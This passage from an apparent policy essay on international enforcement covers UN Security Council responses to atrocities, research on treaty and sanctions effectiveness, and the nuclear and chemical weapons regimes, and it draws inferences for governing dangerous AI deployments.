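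He then tested five possible explanations: the extent of the suffering, spillover into neighbouring countries (such as refugees), the target state's power to resist, earlier involvement by international institutions, and media attention. He used fuzzy-set comparison, which identifies combinations of conditions that go with a response. Each crisis gets a score from 0 (fully out) to 1 (fully in) for how far it belongs to a set, such as crises with great suffering, and 0.5 is the crossover point. For measures such as the number of refugees, Binder chose which figures counted as 0, 0.5 and 1 and used a formula to calculate the scores in between.

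A crisis's score for a combination of conditions is the lowest of its scores for the individual conditions. Averaging the scores would obscure the fact that a country with terrible suffering but almost no refugees abroad hardly belongs among crises with both suffering and spillover. When either of two conditions is enough, the crisis gets the higher of the two scores. The score for the absence of a condition is 1 minus the score for its presence.

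Two figures then show how well a combination fits the responses. Both start from the overlap, which is the lower of a crisis's combination score and its response score, added up over all crises. Consistency is the overlap divided by the total of the combination scores, and it falls when the combination is present but the Council does little. Coverage is the overlap divided by the total of the response scores, and it falls when the Council acts without the combination. Three of Binder's crises are enough to show the arithmetic:

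| Crisis | Suffering | Earlier involvement | Spillover | Combination | Response | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 0.82 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Liberia, 1991–1995 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Kosovo | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | | 1.92 | 2.28 | 1.56 |

Consistency here is 1.56 / 1.92, or 0.81, and coverage is 1.56 / 2.28, or 0.68. Liberia lowers consistency because it had every condition in the combination, but the Council went no further than sanctions. Kosovo lowers coverage because the Council imposed sanctions even though the suffering there was limited compared with the other crises.

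Across all 31 crises, Binder found two paths to coercive action:

- great suffering, substantial earlier involvement and serious spillover (consistency 0.92, coverage 0.71),
- great suffering, substantial earlier involvement and a target too weak or friendless to resist (consistency 0.96, coverage 0.56).

Together they account for 11 of the 13 coercive responses. The exceptions are Kosovo and the Angolan crisis of 1991–1994, where the UN had previously sent only a small observer mission. Media attention made no consistent difference to whether the Council acted. Binder also explained 14 of the 18 weak responses. In all 14, the target was strong or had powerful friends, and either institutions had been little involved before or the suffering and spillover were both limited.

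Without the last condition in each path, great suffering and substantial earlier involvement fit Binder's data about as well as the full paths do. A calculation from his published scores gives these two conditions a consistency of 0.93 and a coverage of 0.77. Every crisis in the scores that had both also had serious spillover or a weak target, so the data can't show what the Council would do about a crisis that had neither.

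The target's strength is still a good predictor by itself. If a score above 0.5 counts as strong, the Council took coercive action in 11 of the 15 crises in weak states and in only 2 of the 16 in strong ones (northern Iraq and Kosovo). This is some evidence against the view that suffering drives the choice, but it is also compatible with principled triage, since intervention against a strong state is less likely to succeed.

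Earlier involvement is a less satisfying explanation, because it partly explains intervention by previous intervention. Binder measures it on a scale much like the one for responses, from humanitarian aid up to military action, and he accepts that it can't explain why institutions first became involved. His scoring also ignores timing. Rwanda gets a 1, the highest score, although the French-led force that the Council authorised in June 1994 arrived after most of the victims were dead.

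### Eight authorisations since 2005

*The Politics of Peace Enforcement*, Gwendolyn Whidden's Oxford doctoral thesis (2025), covers the period after states accepted the Responsibility to Protect. She counted 223 cases between 2006 and 2025 in which governments or armed groups killed more than 100 unarmed civilians. The UN Security Council authorised coercive measures in eight of them: Sudan (2006), Côte d'Ivoire and Libya (2011), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (2013), Mali and the Central African Republic (2014), South Sudan (2016) and Haiti (2025).

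That is less than 4%, compared with 42% in Binder's study, but most of the gap probably comes from how Binder and Whidden counted crises and responses. Binder included only major crises. Whidden's threshold of 100 deaths is a tenth of the one many researchers use, and she chose it to catch violence that was still escalating. She also left out resolutions that only renewed existing sanctions or peacekeeping mandates. She argues that the Council almost never acts until deaths exceed 1,000, so by that reasoning many of her 223 cases had very little chance of a response.

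Whidden names three conditions that rule out intervention. The Council can't act on a situation that never reaches its agenda, as with the alleged crimes against humanity in Nicaragua since 2018. It can't act against one of its five permanent members, which would veto the resolution. It also won't authorise force against a global or nuclear power.

In the remaining cases, she argues, the Council acts only after a sequence of events:

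1. Violence against civilians escalates during an armed conflict.
2. Senior UN officials or investigators describe it as actual or possible atrocity crimes.
3. For military force, a regional organisation asks for intervention or endorses it.
4. If armed groups are doing the killing, and the measure is military, the government of the country asks for help.

These events help Council members agree that the violence threatens international peace and that peaceful means have failed. A permanent member allied with the perpetrator can usually block either agreement by disputing that the violence amounts to atrocity crimes or by insisting that diplomacy needs more time. A request from the Secretary-General, troops ready to deploy and strong support for the Responsibility to Protect all make action more likely, but Whidden doesn't consider them necessary.

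She tested the theory on three interventions and three cases without one:

| Case | What the Council did | Regional position or other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan (2006) | Authorised a UN force for Darfur | The African Union endorsed it |
| Côte d'Ivoire (2011) | Imposed sanctions and strengthened the peacekeepers' mandate | The West African bloc ECOWAS asked for intervention |
| Libya (2011) | Imposed sanctions, then authorised force | The Arab League asked for intervention |
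| Syria (2011) | No coercive measures | Regional bodies condemned the violence but didn't back intervention |
| Myanmar (2017) | No coercive measures | The South-East Asian bloc ASEAN didn't back intervention |
| Kenya (2008) | No coercive measures | Mediators secured a settlement |

Authorising a force does not ensure that it deploys. Sudan's president refused to admit the force the Council had authorised for Darfur, and the resolution could not put it there. Ratings of the Council's response to Darfur also depend on when a study's data end. Binder, whose data end in 2004, gave the response a 0.16, the score for humanitarian aid. Whidden counts the same conflict, two years later, as one of eight successes in securing a resolution.

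### Libya and Syria in 2011

Protests against Muammar Qaddafi began in Libya in mid-February 2011 and became an armed conflict within days. UN officials warned of possible crimes against humanity. On 26 February the UN Security Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes, and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. Qaddafi kept fighting. The Gulf Cooperation Council and then the Arab League called for a no-fly zone. The African Union opposed foreign military intervention, but Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, sided with the Arab League. On 17 March the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupation force, and air strikes began two days later.

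Ten members voted for that resolution and five abstained, including Russia and China, which could allow a war without supporting it. Whidden's sequence helps explain their abstentions. The sanctions of 26 February had given Qaddafi a chance to stop, and a request from the Arab League made it harder to present the operation as a purely Western project.

Syrian government forces began shooting protesters in the spring of 2011. The UN estimated that more than 5,000 people had died by December, and its investigators reported crimes against humanity. In October, Russia and China vetoed a European draft resolution in the Security Council that condemned the repression and only raised the possibility of later sanctions. The Arab League suspended Syria's membership in November and imposed its own sanctions. It asked the Council to support a plan for a political transition but didn't request force.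 Russia and China vetoed a resolution backing that plan in February 2012.

Syria thus failed to meet two of the conditions that Whidden considers necessary, because there was no regional request for force and Syria had an ally among the permanent members. The comparison with Libya can't show which mattered more, or whether an Arab request for air strikes would have changed Russia's vote. It probably wouldn't have, since Russia had vetoed much milder texts. The condition about allies also nearly restates the voting rules, since a permanent member can veto action against its ally. Binder quotes an earlier observation that explaining Council action by the permanent members' interests "often approaches tautology". The finding about regional requests is more informative, because the Charter doesn't require one.

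The two decisions weren't independent either. NATO's air campaign helped Libyan rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and Russia and China objected that this went far beyond protecting civilians. They were then less willing to accept even a vague threat of sanctions against Syria. The Council's action in Libya may therefore be part of why it did nothing about Syria, and a comparison that treats crises as separate trials leaves out this effect.

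Whidden derived her conditions from the same record she was explaining, and eight authorisations are too few to show with much confidence that any condition is necessary. Binder, who used a different period and definition, found that no single condition was necessary. But both found that powerful states and their friends are mostly exempt.

### What the pattern would mean for AI

No study has tested these findings on AI, so applying them to it is an inference. The leading frontier developers are in the United States and China, both nuclear-armed permanent members of the Council. If either government were responsible for a dangerous deployment, Whidden's blocking conditions would rule out any coercive resolution against it. If A were an ally of either, a resolution against A would probably fail too.

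A private firm isn't a state, and a government might let the Council act against a firm that had embarrassed it. But that government could also restrain the firm under its own laws, so the Council would be most useful when the government didn't want to act.

C would have trouble even if A had no powerful allies, because closed hospital wards are unlikely to cause 1,000 deaths during an armed conflict. C might do better to seek a public finding from UN officials and an appeal from its regional organisation, since both seem to have influenced Council members before. Mild measures may also be easier to get, since the Council sent at least humanitarian aid in 29 of Binder's 31 crises.

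### What treaties achieve

Studies of which crises draw a response don't measure whether the response works. The broadest evidence on comprehensive commitments comes from a review of research on treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They combined 199 estimates from the 82 better studies, which covered 53 treaties. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended, while those on human rights, the environment and humanitarian matters mostly did not.

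In their policy brief on the review, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman explain that the team compared results using Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate. Researchers can use it to compare effects on trade flows and torture rates, which have no common unit, but it measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large the effect is. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 and an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 both give a Z of 2. A treaty with a small effect could therefore do well in such a comparison if researchers had measured that effect precisely.

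Hoffman and colleagues thought enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that could make the weaker kinds of treaty more effective. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) describes enforcement as penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Clauses on complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This seems to count against proposals that would begin with incident reports and audits. But an inspection clause that achieves nothing alone may still make penalties possible, and comparing clauses one at a time could easily miss that effect.

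The result also depends on what counts as enforcement. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the protocol for a review of this kind, lists "naming and shaming" as an enforcement mechanism alongside fines and legal penalties. A treaty that publishes the names of violators would count as enforced under this definition, but only as transparent under a stricter one.

In a summary published by Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman adds that treaties seemed to have their effects through socialisation, as governments absorbed the norms they were discussing. Ratification had a much smaller effect, and entry into force had none. Negotiation may persuade governments, or governments may negotiate treaties about things they have already decided to do, in which case the improvement would have come anyway.

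The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and Poirier and Hoffman caution that researchers have studied many of them too little. A finding about 53 treaties is weak evidence about an AI treaty that nobody has signed. Exporters also notice quickly when a foreign government breaks a trade treaty, and they press their own government to respond. An AI safety treaty might lack that advantage.

### Why high compliance can be misleading

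In the 1990s, some scholars argued that states keep most of their treaties with hardly any enforcement. They thought violations mostly came from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that the best remedies were advice, money and openness. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that these scholars had overlooked how states choose their treaties.

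Downs and colleagues argue that states can keep a perfect record of compliance by promising only what they would have done anyway. They compare states to school orchestras. If a school board cuts rehearsals by 75% and finds no increase in mistakes at concerts, it might conclude that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

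Their model shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two states each start with a tariff of 100% and agree to equal cuts. Either can cheat by raising its tariff again while the other's stays low. The other then punishes it by abandoning the cuts for a number of periods. As the agreed cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. With an interest rate of 5% per period, a 5% cut needs two periods of punishment. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than 37.19%. These figures depend on the model's assumed payoffs and aren't estimates for real tariffs, let alone for AI.

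The history of world trade rules fits the argument fairly well. Under the old system, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members formally authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

Oil tankers are a more useful precedent for AI. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges ranged from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Tanker owners complied almost perfectly, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space.

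Scholars who stressed openness had cited this case as evidence because the new rule made violations easy to see. Downs and colleagues replied that detention also mattered. The two explanations are hard to separate because both changes happened at the same time. A comparable AI rule would let any country refuse a model that lacked a safety certificate. That could work on a firm that wants customers abroad, but it would not stop criminals who have their own copy and don't need any country to accept it.

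Detection doesn't always lead to a response. After the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about. Weak enforcement also led to serious violations under eleven international fisheries commissions, because governments saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while others ignored the limits.

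Downs and colleagues picked these cases as counterexamples, so the cases can't show how often enforcement is decisive. They concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but they concentrate on enforcement because they think governments know better how to use it. They also suggest that a treaty might be deeper if it admitted only states that will seldom want to cheat, but leave open whether states face a trade-off between depth and wide membership.

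### Whether sanctions work

Selective responses often take the form of sanctions. The best-known figures on sanctions come from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and, for the 2007 third edition, Barbara Oegg. That edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* covers 204 episodes and rates 34% as at least partly successful. Each episode gets a score from 1 to 4 for the result and another from 1 to 4 for how much sanctions contributed to it. The two scores are multiplied, and a product of 9 or more counts as a success, so both have to be at least 3.

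Both scores require judgement, and critics have disputed them. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought force had decided 18 of the others, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded. His count lowers the success rate from about 35% to 4%. Elliott replied that sanctions can contribute to a result alongside other pressure, including military pressure. Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace war, which is a harder test than whether they help.

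The threat of sanctions can be effective even when most imposed sanctions fail. Suppose governments threaten 100 targets, 40 give way at once, and 15 of the other 60 give way after sanctions begin. A study of imposed sanctions would find a 25% success rate, even though the policy worked on 55 of the 100 targets. To reduce this problem, Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi included threats in their dataset, which covers 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005. The dataset still depends on public records, so it may miss private warnings that worked.

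Researchers have also disagreed about whether sanctions work better when many states join. Several early studies found that unilateral sanctions succeeded more often, but Bapat and Morgan (2009) found the opposite with the newer data. The comparison is difficult partly because a government may seek partners mainly when the target is too tough to handle alone. Multilateral sanctions would then be used in harder cases, and their success rate would understate how much the partners helped.

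Whether a response works also depends on its aim. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho judged UN sanctions against particular people, firms and goods on three separate aims: changing the target's behaviour, limiting what it could do, and stigmatising it. They found that the sanctions changed behaviour in about a tenth of episodes and achieved each of the other aims in roughly a quarter. Changed behaviour is the right measure for B's demand that the firm withdraw its model, but not for export limits on chips, which mostly aim to limit what a developer can do.

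### Easy treaties and hard cases

Governments choose which treaties to join and which crises receive help. Because these choices aren't random, as a researcher would want, estimates of the effects of treaties and of help tend to be wrong in opposite directions.

Suppose six of ten states already test AI models before release and have two serious incidents a year each, while the other four don't test and have ten each. If the first six sign a treaty requiring tests, members will have eight fewer incidents a year each than non-members, even though the treaty prevented none. Comparing each state's incidents before and after it joined would show that the treaty made no difference. But if a state joined just as a new government was about to tighten its rules anyway, this comparison could wrongly attribute the effect of those rules to the treaty.

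Interventions often target the worst cases. Binder cites research by Virginia Page Fortna showing that peacekeepers go to the more difficult conflicts. So if wars with peacekeepers last as long as wars without them, the peacekeepers may have done considerable good. But Fortna also found that peacekeepers avoid militarily strong states, which could make their record look better than it would if they went everywhere.

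Statistical controls can adjust for measured differences, such as deaths or army size, but not for a private assurance from a permanent member of the UN Security Council or a minister's sense that a rescue will succeed. An AI study would be harder still, because governments may keep both the attack and their response secret.

### Whether expected rescue encourages violence

The American political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) that rebels take more risks when they expect a rescue. He drew on interviews with Bosnian Muslim and Kosovo Albanian leaders to argue that hopes of outside help encouraged them to challenge much stronger opponents. He later argued that the intervention in Libya had encouraged Syria's opposition to take up arms.

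Kuperman's interviews are good evidence that some leaders considered foreign help, but weaker evidence that those leaders would otherwise have stayed at peace. People recalling a war they survived may overstate how carefully they planned it. The Syrian government was shooting protesters, which gave Syrians an obvious reason to fight that had nothing to do with Libya.

Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams tested the claim against the wider record in *On the Limits of Moral Hazard* (2012). They reasoned that if the Responsibility to Protect encouraged rebellion, rebellions should have become more common as the doctrine gained support, and they found no such rise. This counts against a large general effect, but it doesn't rule out an effect in a few conflicts where a powerful outsider had shown sympathy. A rebel leader cares about the chance of rescue in their own war, which may be far higher or lower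 than Whidden's average of less than 4%.

A reliable promise to intervene might also restrain governments that would otherwise attack civilians. Andrew Kydd and Scott Straus (2013) modeled both this restraint and moral hazard, and found that outside intervention can still reduce atrocities, particularly if the outsider is fairly neutral between the sides. Their result supports commitments to protect civilians more than commitments to help one side win.

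Some triggers for intervention could make the problem worse. If rebel leaders believed that intervention would follow once 1,000 civilians had died, they might see provoking the government as a way to reach that number. A trigger based on a government action, such as bombing a hospital, would be harder for rebels to bring about, though they could still try to provoke it.

Hospitals in C have much less reason than rebels to provoke an attack, so moral hazard would probably be milder with AI. Hospitals might postpone repairs to their computers if they expected B to stop the attackers. Punishing the deployer would give them little reason to delay repairs, because their patients would already have suffered before the penalty came. A fund that covered hospitals' losses would tempt them more, but it could limit this by paying in full only if they had kept working backups.

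## The record with nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals

Individual cases can show how a regime copes once a member cheats, which averages over many treaties and crises can't. The treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals have each bound nearly every state for decades, so they can be compared on who joined, how breaches were discovered, who responded, which similar cases the responders left alone, and what followed. The results differ sharply. Governments have bombed some suspected nuclear programmes and sold reactors to countries that already had nuclear weapons. They mostly overlooked Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s but punished some of Syria's thirty years later. They have enforced the ozone treaty with money and trade rules alone.

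### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has two classes of member. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, so they may keep their weapons, but they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections, and in return has a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

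The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Each non-nuclear member declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, compare the results with the state's records, and leave cameras and seals behind. If a state declares 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% and inspectors can find only 70, the missing 30 kilograms contain 27 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb work. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon. The inspectors aim to notice such a loss early enough for other states to react.

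This system took decades to build. The agency's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it agreed a model for wider inspections only in the early 1970s (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Even then, inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, hid a large weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement from 1997, lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take dust samples, but states can choose whether to accept it. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year, at over 1,400 facilities, and had drawn conclusions about 179 states (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate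 access*).

Inspectors report what they find, but a board of 35 governments decides whether a state has failed to comply and whether to report it to the Security Council. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The board expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea to the Council. Two years later it reported Iran for concealing a much larger programme. The difference in scale and South Korea's cooperation would each justify different treatment, but South Korea's alliance with the United States may also have helped.

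In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number down, but so did alliances, cost and American pressure.

### Threats that rarely had to be carried out

The political scientist Nicholas Miller studied the American part of this pressure in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries seeking the means to build a bomb, which made the threat of sanctions believable. Miller found that sanctions had since failed to stop weapons programmes already under way, but that the threat of sanctions had deterred other states from starting them. His evidence includes a statistical analysis of countries between 1950 and 2000 and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, both of which gave up nuclear projects under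 American pressure.

Miller's explanation is that leaders consider sanctions before starting a programme. Those who depend heavily on American trade or protection don't start one, so the only governments left to punish are isolated ones with little to lose. Supplier states also tightened their export controls in the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate completely. But if Miller is right, a motivated enforcer can achieve far more than its visible successes suggest, mainly by deterring its friends.

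Sanctions can't stop a shipment that is already at sea. In December 2002 the Spanish navy boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, and the United States had to let it go because no law forbade the sale. The following May, George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members promise to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods where their own laws and international law allow it. The initiative began with 11 states, and more than 100 now support it, though China has not joined. It has no treaty, headquarters or budget, and each state decides case by case whether to take part in an interception.

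The Proliferation Security Initiative's best-known success was the interception of the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship diverted to Italy in October 2003 with parts for uranium centrifuges bound for Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American officials disagreed about whether the interception was part of the initiative or a separate intelligence operation, and Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States for months. The initiative gives its members no new right to board foreign ships without consent. Its main contribution has probably been to get customs officers, navies and lawyers to practise together before they need to act.

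### Bombing Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted inspections of the reactor. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to the IAEA, but it imposed no sanctions.

People still disagree about whether the strike worked. Its defenders point out that Iraq lost its most direct route to plutonium, that France never rebuilt the reactor, and that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made it very hard to produce plutonium at Osirak in secret. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that the attack forced Iraq onto the slower route of enriching uranium, but also led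 Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later, it finds, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapon.

The dispute therefore depends largely on what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. The strike gained time if he had already decided to build a bomb, but led him to that decision if he was still undecided. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence favours the second view, though nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the strike. In either case, inspectors knew about Osirak but missed most of what replaced it until they gained access after the Gulf War.

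On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert, which American officials later described as a plutonium reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and bulldozed the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the agency's board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Syria isn't known to have restarted its reactor programme. But it had relied on foreign help for the reactor, and within four years of the strike its government was fighting a civil war, so the case is weak evidence of how a stronger state would react.

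### Iran since June 2025

Iran is a much harder case than Iraq or Syria because it had several enrichment plants and the skills to build more. For at least ten years, the limits Iran accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal would have kept it at least a year away from producing enough uranium for one weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

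On 12 June 2025, the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Israel attacked the next day. The Arms Control Association reports that inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Esfahan that day. They had to cancel, and months later they still didn't know exactly where the plant was.

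Opportunity helps explain when Israel attacked. Israel had weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and believed it had damaged Iran's air defences (Congressional Research Service, *Israeli Attack on Iran*). But analysts thought Israel lacked bombs able to destroy Iran's deepest nuclear sites (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Are Iran’s Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?*). The United States had such bombs, and it joined the attack on 22 June with more than 125 aircraft, including seven B-2 bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

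The bombing probably disabled the two operating enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow. President Trump said it had "completely and totally obliterated" the key facilities. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel nevertheless went to war with Iran again. Members of Congress who supported the new war cited Iran's efforts to rebuild its nuclear programme, while others asked why the war was necessary if Trump's claim was true (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs*, 2026). That autumn Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair the bombed facilities (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). He and the war's supporters could both be right if Iran was working elsewhere. Attention had turned to a site called Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump repeatedly threatened to strike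 (Al-Monitor, *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?*, 2026).

The strikes have also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear activities. Iran let them into undamaged sites at least once in the months after June 2025, but not into the bombed ones. It ended an agreement on resuming inspections after the IAEA board passed a critical resolution that November (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60% enriched uranium remain at one site, but it can't check. On 13 November 2026 it reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog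 urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

The official process has produced very little since then. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. After the board's 2006 referral, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council is unlikely to act because either country can veto a resolution, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains.

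Iranian officials now use the attacks as an argument against inspection. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said that Iran had built its underground sites because of the threat of attack, and that the agency couldn't demand access while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). In September 2026 the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that Iran might reconsider its NPT membership but had not decided, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Iran Says US and Israel Could Push Tehran Towards NPT Exit*, 2026). That month 32 former officials called for immediate withdrawal. The former diplomat Hossein Mousavian shares their anger at double standards but thinks that leaving would invite more attacks before Iran had any weapon to deter them (Tabnak,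 *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*).

It is too soon to say whether the strikes have made an Iranian bomb less likely. They destroyed plants that would have taken years to build, and the limits in the 2015 deal would have begun to expire in January 2026 anyway. But inspectors can no longer monitor the uranium that mattered most, and Iran has a stronger reason to want a weapon than before.

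### Four nuclear powers outside the treaty

Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, while Iraq, Syria and Iran were attacked for apparently seeking them. Other governments treated these countries very differently.

| State | Relation to the NPT | Route to the bomb | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Secret programme, probably complete by the late 1960s | The United States stopped pressing it to join in 1969 |
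| India | Never joined | First test in 1974, more in 1998 | Brief American sanctions after 1998, then an exemption from suppliers' export rules in 2008 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tests in 1998 | American aid cut in 1979, restored during the Afghan war, cut again in 1990 |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | First test in 2006 | Security Council sanctions, but no strike |

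Only North Korea had promised not to build a bomb, so the other three broke no commitment under the treaty. This legal difference is real but doesn't explain the pattern. The United States restored Pakistan's aid because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The suppliers exempted India after Washington decided to make it a partner. North Korea did break its promise, and the Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. A principled enforcer could justify restraint by the likely harm of a war, but not by Pakistan's usefulness in Afghanistan.

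The pattern also gives governments a reason not to join a treaty. A member that accepts inspections reveals the location of its plants to potential attackers, while a state that stays outside and finishes its weapons is fairly safe from attack. An AI treaty could create the same incentive if it required close inspections of its members but left outsiders alone.

Resentment of this unevenness and anger at the slow pace of disarmament have damaged the treaty's diplomacy. The review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. Negotiators had already removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance and every mention of North Korea's programme from the draft (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concluded that such conferences can't ignore regional issues but should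 not focus on them. Six months later the members were still divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy (Khotcholava, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, 2026).

Yet nearly all the non-nuclear members have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against Brilmayer's view that states would rather have no rule than a reciprocal rule that a great power enforces when convenient. Most NPT members seem to value their neighbours' restraint enough to tolerate double standards. North Korea's departure and the debate in Iran suggest that this tolerance has limits, especially among states that expect the rules to be enforced against them.

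### Chemical attacks by Iraq and Syria

Horror at gas warfare in the First World War led states to adopt the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons. Iraq was a party to the protocol, but from 1983 it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops, and in March 1988 it killed several thousand Kurdish civilians with chemical weapons in the town of Halabja. UN experts had confirmed chemical attacks as early as 1984. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons more than once and named Iraq in 1986, but after Halabja it called on both sides to refrain from using them and imposed no sanctions. The United States kept sharing intelligence with Iraq because it feared an Iranian victory.

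The norm was therefore universal and the evidence clear, but no one was willing to enforce it. Chesterman (2026) notes a similar tolerance today in *Architecture Without an Architect?*: many governments that worry about autonomous weapons have quietly accepted Ukraine's use of them because they sympathise with its cause.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes much further than the Geneva Protocol. Members may not make or possess chemical weapons, and they must declare and destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects both military stocks and civilian chemical plants. Members may not sell certain dangerous ingredients to non-members, which gives countries with a chemical industry a reason to join. The convention has 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.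 By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

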